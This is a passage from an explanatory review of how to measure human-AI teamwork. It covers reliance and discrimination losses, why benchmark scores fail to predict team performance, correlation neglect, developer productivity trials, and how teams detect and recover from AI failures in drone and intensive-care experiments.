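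Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 2 / 10 = 0.2

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 12 / 10 = 1.2

Ideal teamwork could add 10 points to the AI's score, and both losses are fractions of that gain. Together they come to 1.4, so the team lost 14 points and scored 4 points below the AI alone. Following the AI too rarely accounts for 2 of the 14 lost points, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 12.

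A rate of agreement can't reveal this, because people with the same rate can get very different results:

| Good advice taken (of 20) | Right answers given up (of 10) | Final answers that match the AI's | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 88% | 88 |
| 12 | 6 | 88% | 76 |
| 8 | 10 | 88% | 68 |

The diagnosis also depends on what the person could have known. The perfect chooser in this calculation knows every right answer, whereas the ideal decision-maker in the framework knows only how likely each member is to be right, given what they can see about the case. If nothing about the 30 disagreements indicated who was right, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, for a score of 80. Following it in a random 60% of disagreements would give 76 on average, which is exactly what she got. All of her loss would then come from relying on the AI too little, and advising her to be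 more selective would not help because she would have no basis for choosing.

Real cases, such as written reviews, are nearly all unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about cases exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit by treating every case as fully predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They used the upper limit in their main analyses and checked their conclusions against the lower one.

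A reanalysis covered three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even ideal use of their answers would have added almost nothing.

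In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These gains are not clear evidence of better judgement, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

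### Asking for a first answer changes the result

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's. One reason, according to *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), is that people who see the advice with the question have less incentive to think for themselves, which can make overreliance look artificially high. But many real AI tools show their advice immediately, and asking people to answer first may make reliance look artificially low.

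*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the timing of an AI's advice affects how often people accept it. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after committing to a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. The second group revised only 5% of the provisional diagnoses that differed from the AI's.

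Answering before seeing the AI's answer made radiologists agree with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the group that answered first was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, but the study had too few radiologists to detect small differences. The correct answers also depended on judgement, since a finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it.

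*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less likely to be misled by bad AI advice if they made their own judgment first. According to the paper, however, people may also become attached to their first answer and resist good advice.

A person's first answer can also change a chatbot's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, some clinicians gave their own diagnoses before the AI offered a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% when the AI gave its opinion first. If the AI repeats the person's answer, there are fewer disagreements from which to measure reliance. Researchers can avoid this by generating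 the advice before the AI sees the person's answer.

### When the person only reviews

When an agent does the whole task, the person gives no first answer for researchers to record. The bookkeeper never drafts the 200 entries herself, so researchers cannot tell from a log which ones she would have got right. They can instead plant errors in the agent's work. If they plant 10 wrong entries among 190 sound ones, and she approves 3 of the wrong entries and rejects 4 of the sound ones, her overreliance is 3/10 = 30% and her underreliance is 4/190 = 2.1%.

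*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group missed fewer errors than the what-if group, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no such questions. People reviewing a good agent's work would normally see errors in far fewer than three out of five tasks, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

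Another option is to compare groups. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI assistance, separately for questions the AI gets right and wrong. This comparison shows the net effect of the assistance without requiring assisted participants to answer on their own first. It cannot show how many people changed their answers, because helpful and harmful changes cancel out.

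Comparing only right and wrong advice can produce dramatic results that are harder to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Without the radiologists' answers from before they saw the suggestions, researchers can't tell how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway.

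Longer work has no single answer to accept or reject. A programmer may ask an agent for a plan, write part of the code, and have the agent fix it. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work the person handed over. A model reads a recording of the session and estimates the steps an average person would have taken without AI. If that is m steps and the recorded session took n, then

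Offloading score = (m − n) / m

The score m is the share of steps that using AI saves, so a job that takes 12 steps with AI and would have taken 20 without it scores 8/20 = 0.4. m is always an estimate because nobody observes the same session without AI. In a test with 40 developers, those with one hour for a task averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308. The researchers expected this difference because earlier work found that people lean on tools more under time pressure. The share of AI-written code that developers kept did not clearly differ between the two groups.

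A high offloading score is not necessarily bad. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. Those who offloaded more to the AI generally understood less, but a few scored fairly high on offloading and still understood their code well. These developers had used the AI to learn about the parts that were new to them.

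## Why benchmark scores often fail to predict teamwork

Most measures of reliance need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive. Standalone benchmarks do not, so people often choose an AI by its benchmark scores. Those scores can be a poor guide to how well a person will do with the same AI, because the benchmark measures its own task badly or because the buyer needed to know something that task doesn't test.

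### A bad test or the wrong question

Even a perfect mathematics benchmark can't show whether an accountant who types in half of a problem will end up with the right answer, because no accountant takes part in the test. A better marking program can correct errors in measuring the AI's mathematics, such as marking the AI wrong for writing "the answer is B" when the program expected just "B", but it can't measure what happens when a person uses the AI.

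Many benchmarks measure their own task badly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so one model's small lead over the others may be luck. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Reusing material also causes problems. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and the score won't predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

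The two kinds of failure can occur together, and one dataset allows a rough estimate of each. The dataset, which Riedl and Weidmann later analysed, comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) and uses questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Chang and colleagues also tested the chatbots alone, using two methods. The usual method allows only a single letter as the answer. The other lets the chatbot reply freely, as it would to a user, and then extracts the answer from its reply.

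Chang and colleagues compared chatbots' single-letter and free-text scores with the accuracy of people using the same chatbots, across ten combinations of chatbot and subject. The single-letter score differed from people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text score by 10. So using the free-text score removed about half of the mismatch.

The choice of test also affects whether the team appears to beat the AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's figures, people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. But when Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o answer freely, it did better in mathematics by itself than people did with its help. This result weakens the evidence that people and GPT-4o achieved synergy.

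Even the better test, which scored the chatbot's free-text answers, poorly predicted how accurately people using the chatbot would answer individual questions. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy on a question and theirs was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected about 0.9 if people had been as accurate as the chatbot on each question.

### What people leave out and what they ignore

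A benchmark gives the AI the whole question and records its answer. In real use, a person decides what to tell the AI and what to do with the reply, and information can get lost at both points.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, such as a young man's sudden severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

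When given the full scenario directly, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but in conversations with participants they did so only about 69% of the time. The participants named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. So the teams lost about 26 percentage points before the chatbot gave its advice and at least another 34 afterwards.

The first loss came partly from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

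The second loss arose because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

A log of accepted and rejected advice would show only the second loss clearly. If a person leaves out a symptom and the chatbot gives bad advice as a result, the log records an AI error, although the chatbot might have been right with the full description.

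The control group's odds of listing a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in 43% of cases overall, while the chatbots alone chose it in 56%.

Medical exam scores did not predict how poorly people would do when using the chatbots. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their test scenarios. In several scenarios, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The participants were acting out written scenarios rather than describing their own symptoms, and the chatbots date from 2024. A newer chatbot may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score would not show that it is.

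Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

The ChatBench conversations show similar losses on school and university questions. Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person copying the question almost exactly and submitting the chatbot's answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts. More than 300 conversations about these questions still ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so most of the errors did not come from people rejecting good advice. In 69% of them, the person's first message was not a close copy of the question, and people often left out a number or a condition that the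 problem depended on. A separate copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages are approximate.

Riedl and Weidmann found that conversation sometimes helped too. GPT-4o nearly always got some questions wrong alone. When people working with it answered those questions correctly, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in about half of the cases. Their way of asking had apparently led it to the right answer when the benchmark's wording had not.

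### When the AI repeats what the person knows

Accurate advice can also make a person who takes it seriously less accurate. Suppose the bookkeeper must decide whether customer A or customer B sent a payment. The name on the transfer favours A by 3 to 1, and the amount favours B by 5 to 1, so together they favour B by 5 to 3. Her AI agent, which has looked only at the name, suggests A. If she treats this as fresh evidence, she counts the name twice, so the odds become 3 × 3 to 5, or 9 to 5 in favour of A, and she switches to the less likely answer.

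Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the MIT study behind the WebWire report, model when it does harm. In their model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap decides by adding

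own evidence + β × the AI's evidence

where β is the weight she gives the AI. The paper calls β "trust", though it is closer to reliance. At β = 1 she takes the AI's evidence at face value. The AI can then make her less accurate than she was alone if the overlap is above 1 − β/2, which is 50% when β is 1, and if the AI is also weak enough compared with her.

According to the model's formulas, if β = 1 and the overlap is 90%, working with an AI that is right 65% of the time alone would lower a person's accuracy from 76% to 75%. At that overlap, the team is the best option only if the AI's accuracy alone is between about 74% and 77%. Above that, the AI does better without the person. If the overlap is only 30%, the team remains the best option until the AI reaches 86%. Whether to add an AI to a team therefore depends on how much of its evidence is new as well as on its accuracy.

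The harm in this example is only about one point. In the paper's main result, a team harmed by double counting does worse than the person but still better than the AI. Both are milder than the harm described in the press release WebWire carried, in which such a team does worse than either member would alone.

In the model, double counting can hurt a team, but the paper's own data do not show this happening. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 315 people from ChatBench, using cases in which the chatbot gave a definite answer. AI help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. The overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the results did not fit the assumption that people ignored the overlap completely. The larger problem was that people gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight it deserved.

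The researchers then simulated a rule that chose either the person's first answer or the AI's, whichever was more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, whereas real people had done so in 70%. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, close to GPT-4o's own 88.4%. With Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people, probably because people, unlike the rule, could read the chatbot's reasoning and spot its mistakes.

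### The same AI at two speeds

A team can also fail because its members act at different speeds. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver onion soup under time pressure. The AI followed the same strategy throughout. In the first study, it acted at full speed, taking one action per game frame. In the second, the researchers slowed it to the pace of human players.

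They compared each mixed team with pairs of people and pairs of AIs:

Ratio = soups delivered by the mixed team / soups delivered by the better of the other two kinds of team

A ratio above 1 means the mixed team beats both pairs. The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. If the better pair delivered 20 soups, the mixed team would deliver about 3 at full speed and 15 at human speed.

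That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because slowing the AI also slowed the pairs of AIs. The AI pairs had a large advantage at full speed but did no better than pairs of people at human speed. Part of the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 therefore came from an easier standard. The mixed teams were still the worst of the three groups in both studies.

How the players divided the work is better evidence that speed matters. At full speed, people did more than the AI at every step. At human speed, the players specialised more: the AI did more of the work of placing onions in the pot, and people did more of the plating and delivery. The AI had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so training it with slower partners might also have helped.

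A benchmark in which the AI plays with copies of itself would strongly favour the fast version, but people who played with that version got the worst results in the first study.

### Strengths and weaknesses that offset each other

Many jobs need several abilities, and an AI may be good at one and poor at another. An AI with a high score for writing may still do badly at work that also needs good pictures.

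In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many online advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, much as a human partner could. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human until after the task.

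People working with the agent made 50% more ads each. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' ads 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than those from human pairs, on a seven-point scale. The raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either group's ads, possibly because the better text and worse images offset each other.

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media site X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two groups of ads performed about equally well. Ju and Aral attribute this to the same offsetting strengths and weaknesses, but the field data can't really confirm it. An extra point for text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so an advantage of 0.32 points would bring about 1% more. If each group received half of the clicks, that is roughly 38 extra clicks, while chance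 would typically shift each group's total by about 60. The test was too small to detect the expected benefit of better text, so the lack of a visible benefit doesn't show that worse images cancelled it out. Image quality also had no clear effect on clicks.

The experiment compared an AI partner with a human one and had no people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to one person's work.

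Ads made with the agent were also more similar to each other. A benchmark that scores answers one at a time would miss this, because each ad can be good even if all fifty ads in a campaign use the same idea.

### The rest of the job

Benchmarks usually test one step of a job, while an organisation cares about the finished work. Suppose a bookkeeper used to spend 10 hours a month drafting entries and 10 hours checking them. An agent that drafts ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, a saving of 45%. If checking its drafts takes 14 hours instead of 10, the total is 15 hours and the saving drops to 25%. A test of drafting speed would show the same tenfold improvement in both cases.

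Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but firms' output of software did not rise to match. They analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and used differences in when firms adopted the tools to estimate the tools' effects. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

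Firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. But a trial that measures only how fast one programmer writes code would miss the delay, because it affects the colleagues who review that code.

### Software developers and their sense of speed

Randomised trials in software development have also produced surprising results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the evaluation organisation METR ran with 16 experienced developers, who worked on projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks.

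For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to these times:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers predicted beforehand | 76 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 minutes |
| What the researchers measured | 119 minutes |

The developers in METR (2025) thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. The size of that slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down. Companies that find benchmarks unhelpful therefore can't rely on their staff's estimates of the time saved instead.

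The slowdown may no longer hold. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the first study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

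These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment in case they were told to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers also became difficult to time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much more.

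### What benchmarks are still good for

Better benchmark scores can come with worse teamwork. As Kong and colleagues recount, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found by 2019 that a more capable AI can hurt a team's performance. Bansal's paper was about updates. To see how an update could do this, suppose the bookkeeper's agent makes 10 mistakes a month, all on foreign-currency payments. She knows this, so she checks all of those payments and catches every mistake. An update cuts the mistakes to 6, but 4 of them are now on domestic payments, which she doesn't check. The agent is more accurate, but the accounts now contain 4 errors a month instead of none.

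Stronger models usually help people more, though not always. In ChatBench, people gained more from GPT-4o than from the weaker Llama, and Kong and colleagues attribute most of that difference to GPT-4o's greater ability. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests the same of much newer models. In this pilot, researchers had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more recent Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI, so METR didn't have to find people willing to work without one, but the pilot can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI.

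Benchmarks also have practical advantages. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, says they are standardised, repeatable and easy to compare, but warns that they miss failures such as an agent not using a tool it needs. Chang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each chatbot to each of their 396 questions, which would be impractical with human participants. They also trained a simulated user to make conversation tests cheaper.

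Benchmarks are useful for narrowing the choice of models before testing a few with people. If a medical chatbot can't identify a condition from a complete description, there is little reason to expect it to do so from a patient's partial one. But the gap between GPT-4o and Llama shrank so much once people used them that a company that sets its minimum benchmark score too high might reject a small model that can run on its employees' own devices and would serve them nearly as well.

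## How well does the team recover when something fails?

A standalone benchmark scores a wrong answer as a failure, but in a team, someone may notice the error and correct it before it does harm. Recovery has four stages: someone detects the problem, works out its cause, corrects it and gets the work back to normal. A team can be good at one stage and bad at another, so each stage needs its own measure.

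### Measuring each stage

Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in the AI agent's drafts over several months. The bookkeeper notices 16 of them and correctly identifies the cause of 12. She fully corrects 14, because she can sometimes fix an entry without knowing why it was wrong. The other 6 errors end up in the filed accounts.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Errors caught ÷ errors planted | 16 / 20 = 80% |
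| Detection | Time from the start of an error until someone notices it | Median of 3 hours, for the 16 caught |
| Diagnosis | Errors correctly diagnosed ÷ errors caught | 12 / 16 = 75% |
| Correction | Errors that reach the outcome ÷ errors planted | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Restored performance | Time from the start of an error until work is back to normal | Median of 5 hours, for the 14 corrected |

Four of the six errors in the accounts remained because she never noticed them, and the other two because she noticed them but didn't fix them properly. More careful checking would help only with the first four. The measures of reliance capture the acceptance of wrong advice, which is a failure to detect an error.

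Diagnosis matters most for errors that recur. If the agent misfiled a payment because a customer had changed its name, correcting the entry fixes this month's accounts, but the same error will happen next month unless the bookkeeper finds out about the new name.

The two medians, like any recovery time, leave out the errors she missed or failed to fix. One remedy is to report the share of errors that people catch within a fixed time, such as one working day, so that an error nobody notices counts against the team.

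A tester who plants errors also knows how many there are to find. In ordinary work, the bookkeeper knows about the 16 errors she caught but not the 4 she missed, so judging by her own records, she would seem to catch everything.

### The performance curve

Resilience engineering, which studies how organisations and technical systems cope with disruption, combines the depth and length of a failure in one picture. A performance curve plots how much work gets done over time. It drops when something fails and rises as the team recovers, and the area between the curve and the normal level is the performance lost:

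Lost performance = ∫ (normal rate − actual rate) dt

Zobel (2010) traces the idea to work on infrastructure by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003. They drew the loss as a "resilience triangle". Its height reflects how well a system withstands a shock, and its width reflects how fast the system recovers.

Two hypothetical teams each normally handle 20 cases an hour. Something fails in both, and each works at its lowest rate for some time before climbing steadily back to normal.

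| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 8 cases an hour | 2 cases an hour |
| Time at the lowest rate | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to climb back | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cases lost at the lowest rate | 12 × 15/60 = 3 | 18 × 5/60 = 1.5 |
| Cases lost during the climb | ½ × 12 × 30/60 = 3 | ½ × 18 × 10/60 = 1.5 |
| Total lost | 6 cases | 3 cases |

Team B falls further but loses half as many cases, because it is back to normal in 15 minutes rather than 45. The loss during the climb is halved because the shortfall shrinks steadily from its full size to zero. Zobel approximates the whole loss by a triangle, which works well if recovery starts immediately. For Team A, this would give a loss of ½ × 12 × 45/60 = 4.5 cases, which is too low because it treats the 15 minutes spent at the bottom as part of the climb.

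The smaller area can still be the worse result. If the cases are emergency calls, five minutes of answering almost nobody may do more damage than 45 minutes of answering slowly. A team may also make up the loss later. If Team A works at 22 cases an hour for the next three hours, it recovers all 6 cases. The calculation also assumes that the team can return to its old level of performance, but if the work has changed permanently, the team has to adapt.

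The choice of what to plot matters even more. In the earlier example, the agent started making wrong bookings at 9:00 and nobody noticed until 13:00. A curve of completed entries stays level all morning and drops at 13:00, when the repair starts, which makes the repair look like the failure. A curve of correct entries drops at 9:00, but nobody can draw it until someone has found the errors.

### Staging failures in a simulated drone

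Researchers mainly at Arizona State University have staged failures for crews flying a simulated drone, the same kind of task as in the aircraft experiment that the National Academies described. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the drone, and a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. They communicate by text chat.

The researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was an AI. It was actually a trained experimenter in another room, who followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary to imitate an earlier software pilot. This method, called Wizard of Oz, let the researchers decide when and how the supposed AI would fail.

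*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) studied 22 crews that each flew ten 40-minute missions. The first mission had no failures. Every later mission had an automation failure, in which a display broke, and an autonomy failure, in which the autonomous pilot behaved incorrectly. The final mission also had a simulated cyberattack. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes how each failure worked.

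| Failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | For five to seven minutes, a screen stopped showing information such as altitude and airspeed | Get the missing information from each other by chat |
| Autonomy | For seven minutes, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, misread a message or left a target before the photo | Notice the problem, then repeat the information or send the pilot back |
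| Cyberattack | The pilot gave false information and flew towards an enemy area | Notice the problem and report it to an intelligence contact |

The researchers counted a crew as having recovered if it got a good photo of the affected target. They also scored how efficiently the crew handled each target, starting from 1,000 points and deducting for time spent there and for bad or missed photos.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports that, with practice, crews overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. They did badly against the cyberattack. One explanation for the opposite trends is that a blank screen is obvious, so a crew only has to learn how to work around it, whereas a crew must first notice that a pilot has misunderstood something. But the trends are hard to interpret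 because the autonomy failure in each of the last three missions was the same type, in which the pilot misread the target information. If that type was harder to overcome than the others, crews could have got worse results without getting worse at recovery.

### What predicted recovery

Demir and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern of messages could predict which crews would recover. They recorded which of the three crew members sent messages in each minute of a mission, ignoring the content. They then compared every minute with every other minute to see how often the same pattern recurred.

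Here is a made-up example with six minutes.

| Minute | Who sent a message |
|---|---|
| 1 | Navigator and pilot |
| 2 | Pilot and photographer |
| 3 | Nobody |
| 4 | Navigator and pilot |
| 5 | Pilot and photographer |
| 6 | Photographer |

Six minutes make 15 pairs, and two of them match: minutes 1 and 4, and minutes 2 and 5. The recurrence rate is therefore 2/15, or 13%. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence. It is 100% here, because minutes 4 and 5 repeat minutes 1 and 2 in order. The length of the longest repeated sequence, here two minutes, indicates how stable the pattern is.

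Together, these measures accounted for 28% of the variation in how many autonomy failures a crew overcame, and 11% for automation failures. Crews with more predictable messages overcame more autonomy failures, and very stable patterns also helped. For automation failures, moderate predictability worked best, and too much stability hurt. Demir and colleagues attribute the result for autonomy failures to persistence, because a pilot that misunderstands needs the same correction repeatedly. A broken display probably requires the crew to change its pattern, because it has to send information along a new route.

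The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The researchers averaged the message patterns over a whole session, including the long stretches when nothing was wrong, so the patterns may not describe what crews did during a failure. They also treated the 88 data points as independent, although these came from only 22 crews.

Determinism may also be a fragile measure. The 2021 paper reports determinism of 56% for a crew that overcame every failure in the last mission and 51% for a crew that overcame only the automation failure. The 2019 paper describes what appear to be the same two crews, but reports 48% for the successful crew and 54% for the other. The order is reversed, so the result seems to depend on details of the calculation.

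### How quickly the crew changes what it is doing

Grimm and colleagues looked at the same 22 crews and at 30 more, who faced harder failures such as a gradual loss of power to every screen. They recorded 39 signals each second, covering messages, controls and the state of the aircraft, and calculated how varied the combinations were over a moving two-minute window. Their measure of variety is entropy:

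Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the window that the system spends in each state. If it stays in one state throughout, entropy is 0. If it divides the time equally among four states, entropy is 2. A rise means that the crew and the aircraft are going through more different states than before, which the researchers call reorganisation.

They took three durations from this curve, all measured from the start of the failure. The time until entropy first becomes unusually high represents starting to respond, the time until it peaks represents adapting, and the time until it is unusually high for the last time represents recovering. If a failure starts at 10:00 and entropy is unusually high from 10:01 to 10:04, with a peak at 10:02, the durations are 60, 120 and 240 seconds.

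During autonomy failures in the first experiment, crews with shorter times in the aircraft's signals handled the affected target more efficiently. The correlations were about −0.33, so the times accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. In the second experiment, some correlations reached about −0.5, but for different signals and with as few as 23 crews. Crews reorganised more during failures than in routine flight, but the best crews did so no more than the weakest. If the measure is right, speed matters more than the amount of change.

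The first experiment involved 192 correlations, about ten of which would look significant by chance alone, so Grimm and colleagues concentrated on those above 0.3. They also found that the signals that best predicted performance changed with the type of failure, so someone monitoring a real crew would not know in advance which ones to watch.

The times also don't show whether a crew missed a failure. The researchers defined "unusually high" relative to the entropy during that same failure, so they could always calculate all three times, and even a crew that never notices anything wrong gets a recovery time. They also didn't measure diagnosis separately, so a crew that understood the problem may look the same as one that tried things until something worked.

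### Recovering well or barely falling

Grimm and colleagues also used a simpler recovery score, a crew's efficiency on the target after the failure minus its efficiency on the target the failure affected. The first two rows below come from the first experiment, and the third is invented.

| Crew | Affected target | Next target | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely affected | 938 | 974 | 36 |
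| Badly affected, then recovered | 622 | 935 | 313 |
| Weak on both | 620 | 640 | 20 |

When recovery is measured as improvement after a failure, scores are highest for crews whose performance first fell sharply and then improved. The crew that coped best scores low, close to the crew that did badly throughout, because neither improved much. The measure therefore can't distinguish robustness, which is keeping performance up during the failure, from consistently poor performance.

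The researchers dealt with this by classifying crews on both targets. In their count, 29 did well on both, 9 did badly and then well, 19 did badly on both, and none did well and then badly. These numbers are approximate, since they add up to 57 and only 52 crews took part, but most of the crews with low recovery scores were robust. The performance curve avoids the problem because it compares a team with its own normal level, so a team whose performance hardly drops has hardly any lost area.

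### Testing people with good, mediocre and bad AI

The drone experiments varied the kind of failure. Joint Activity Testing, a method from Ohio State University, instead varies how well the AI performs, from very good to very bad, and measures how well people perform at each level. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published their largest test in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and summarised it in the AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

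Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. They rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others. There were four conditions: no AI, a prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Participants could always see the patient's vital signs and lab results.

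Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100% is possible because the score is based on how well the ratings separate emergency patients from the others. Suppose that without AI, people rate emergency patients 4 points higher. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 6.4 points. At 100% worse, the gap is zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the groups. At 120% worse, it is −0.8, which means people are more worried about the patients who are fine than about the emergency patients.

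Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that misled the algorithm, so the two could in principle have corrected each other's mistakes. But participants followed the algorithm's prediction even when the data on the screen contradicted it. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. Follow-up analyses suggested that recovery failed at the detection stage, because participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right.

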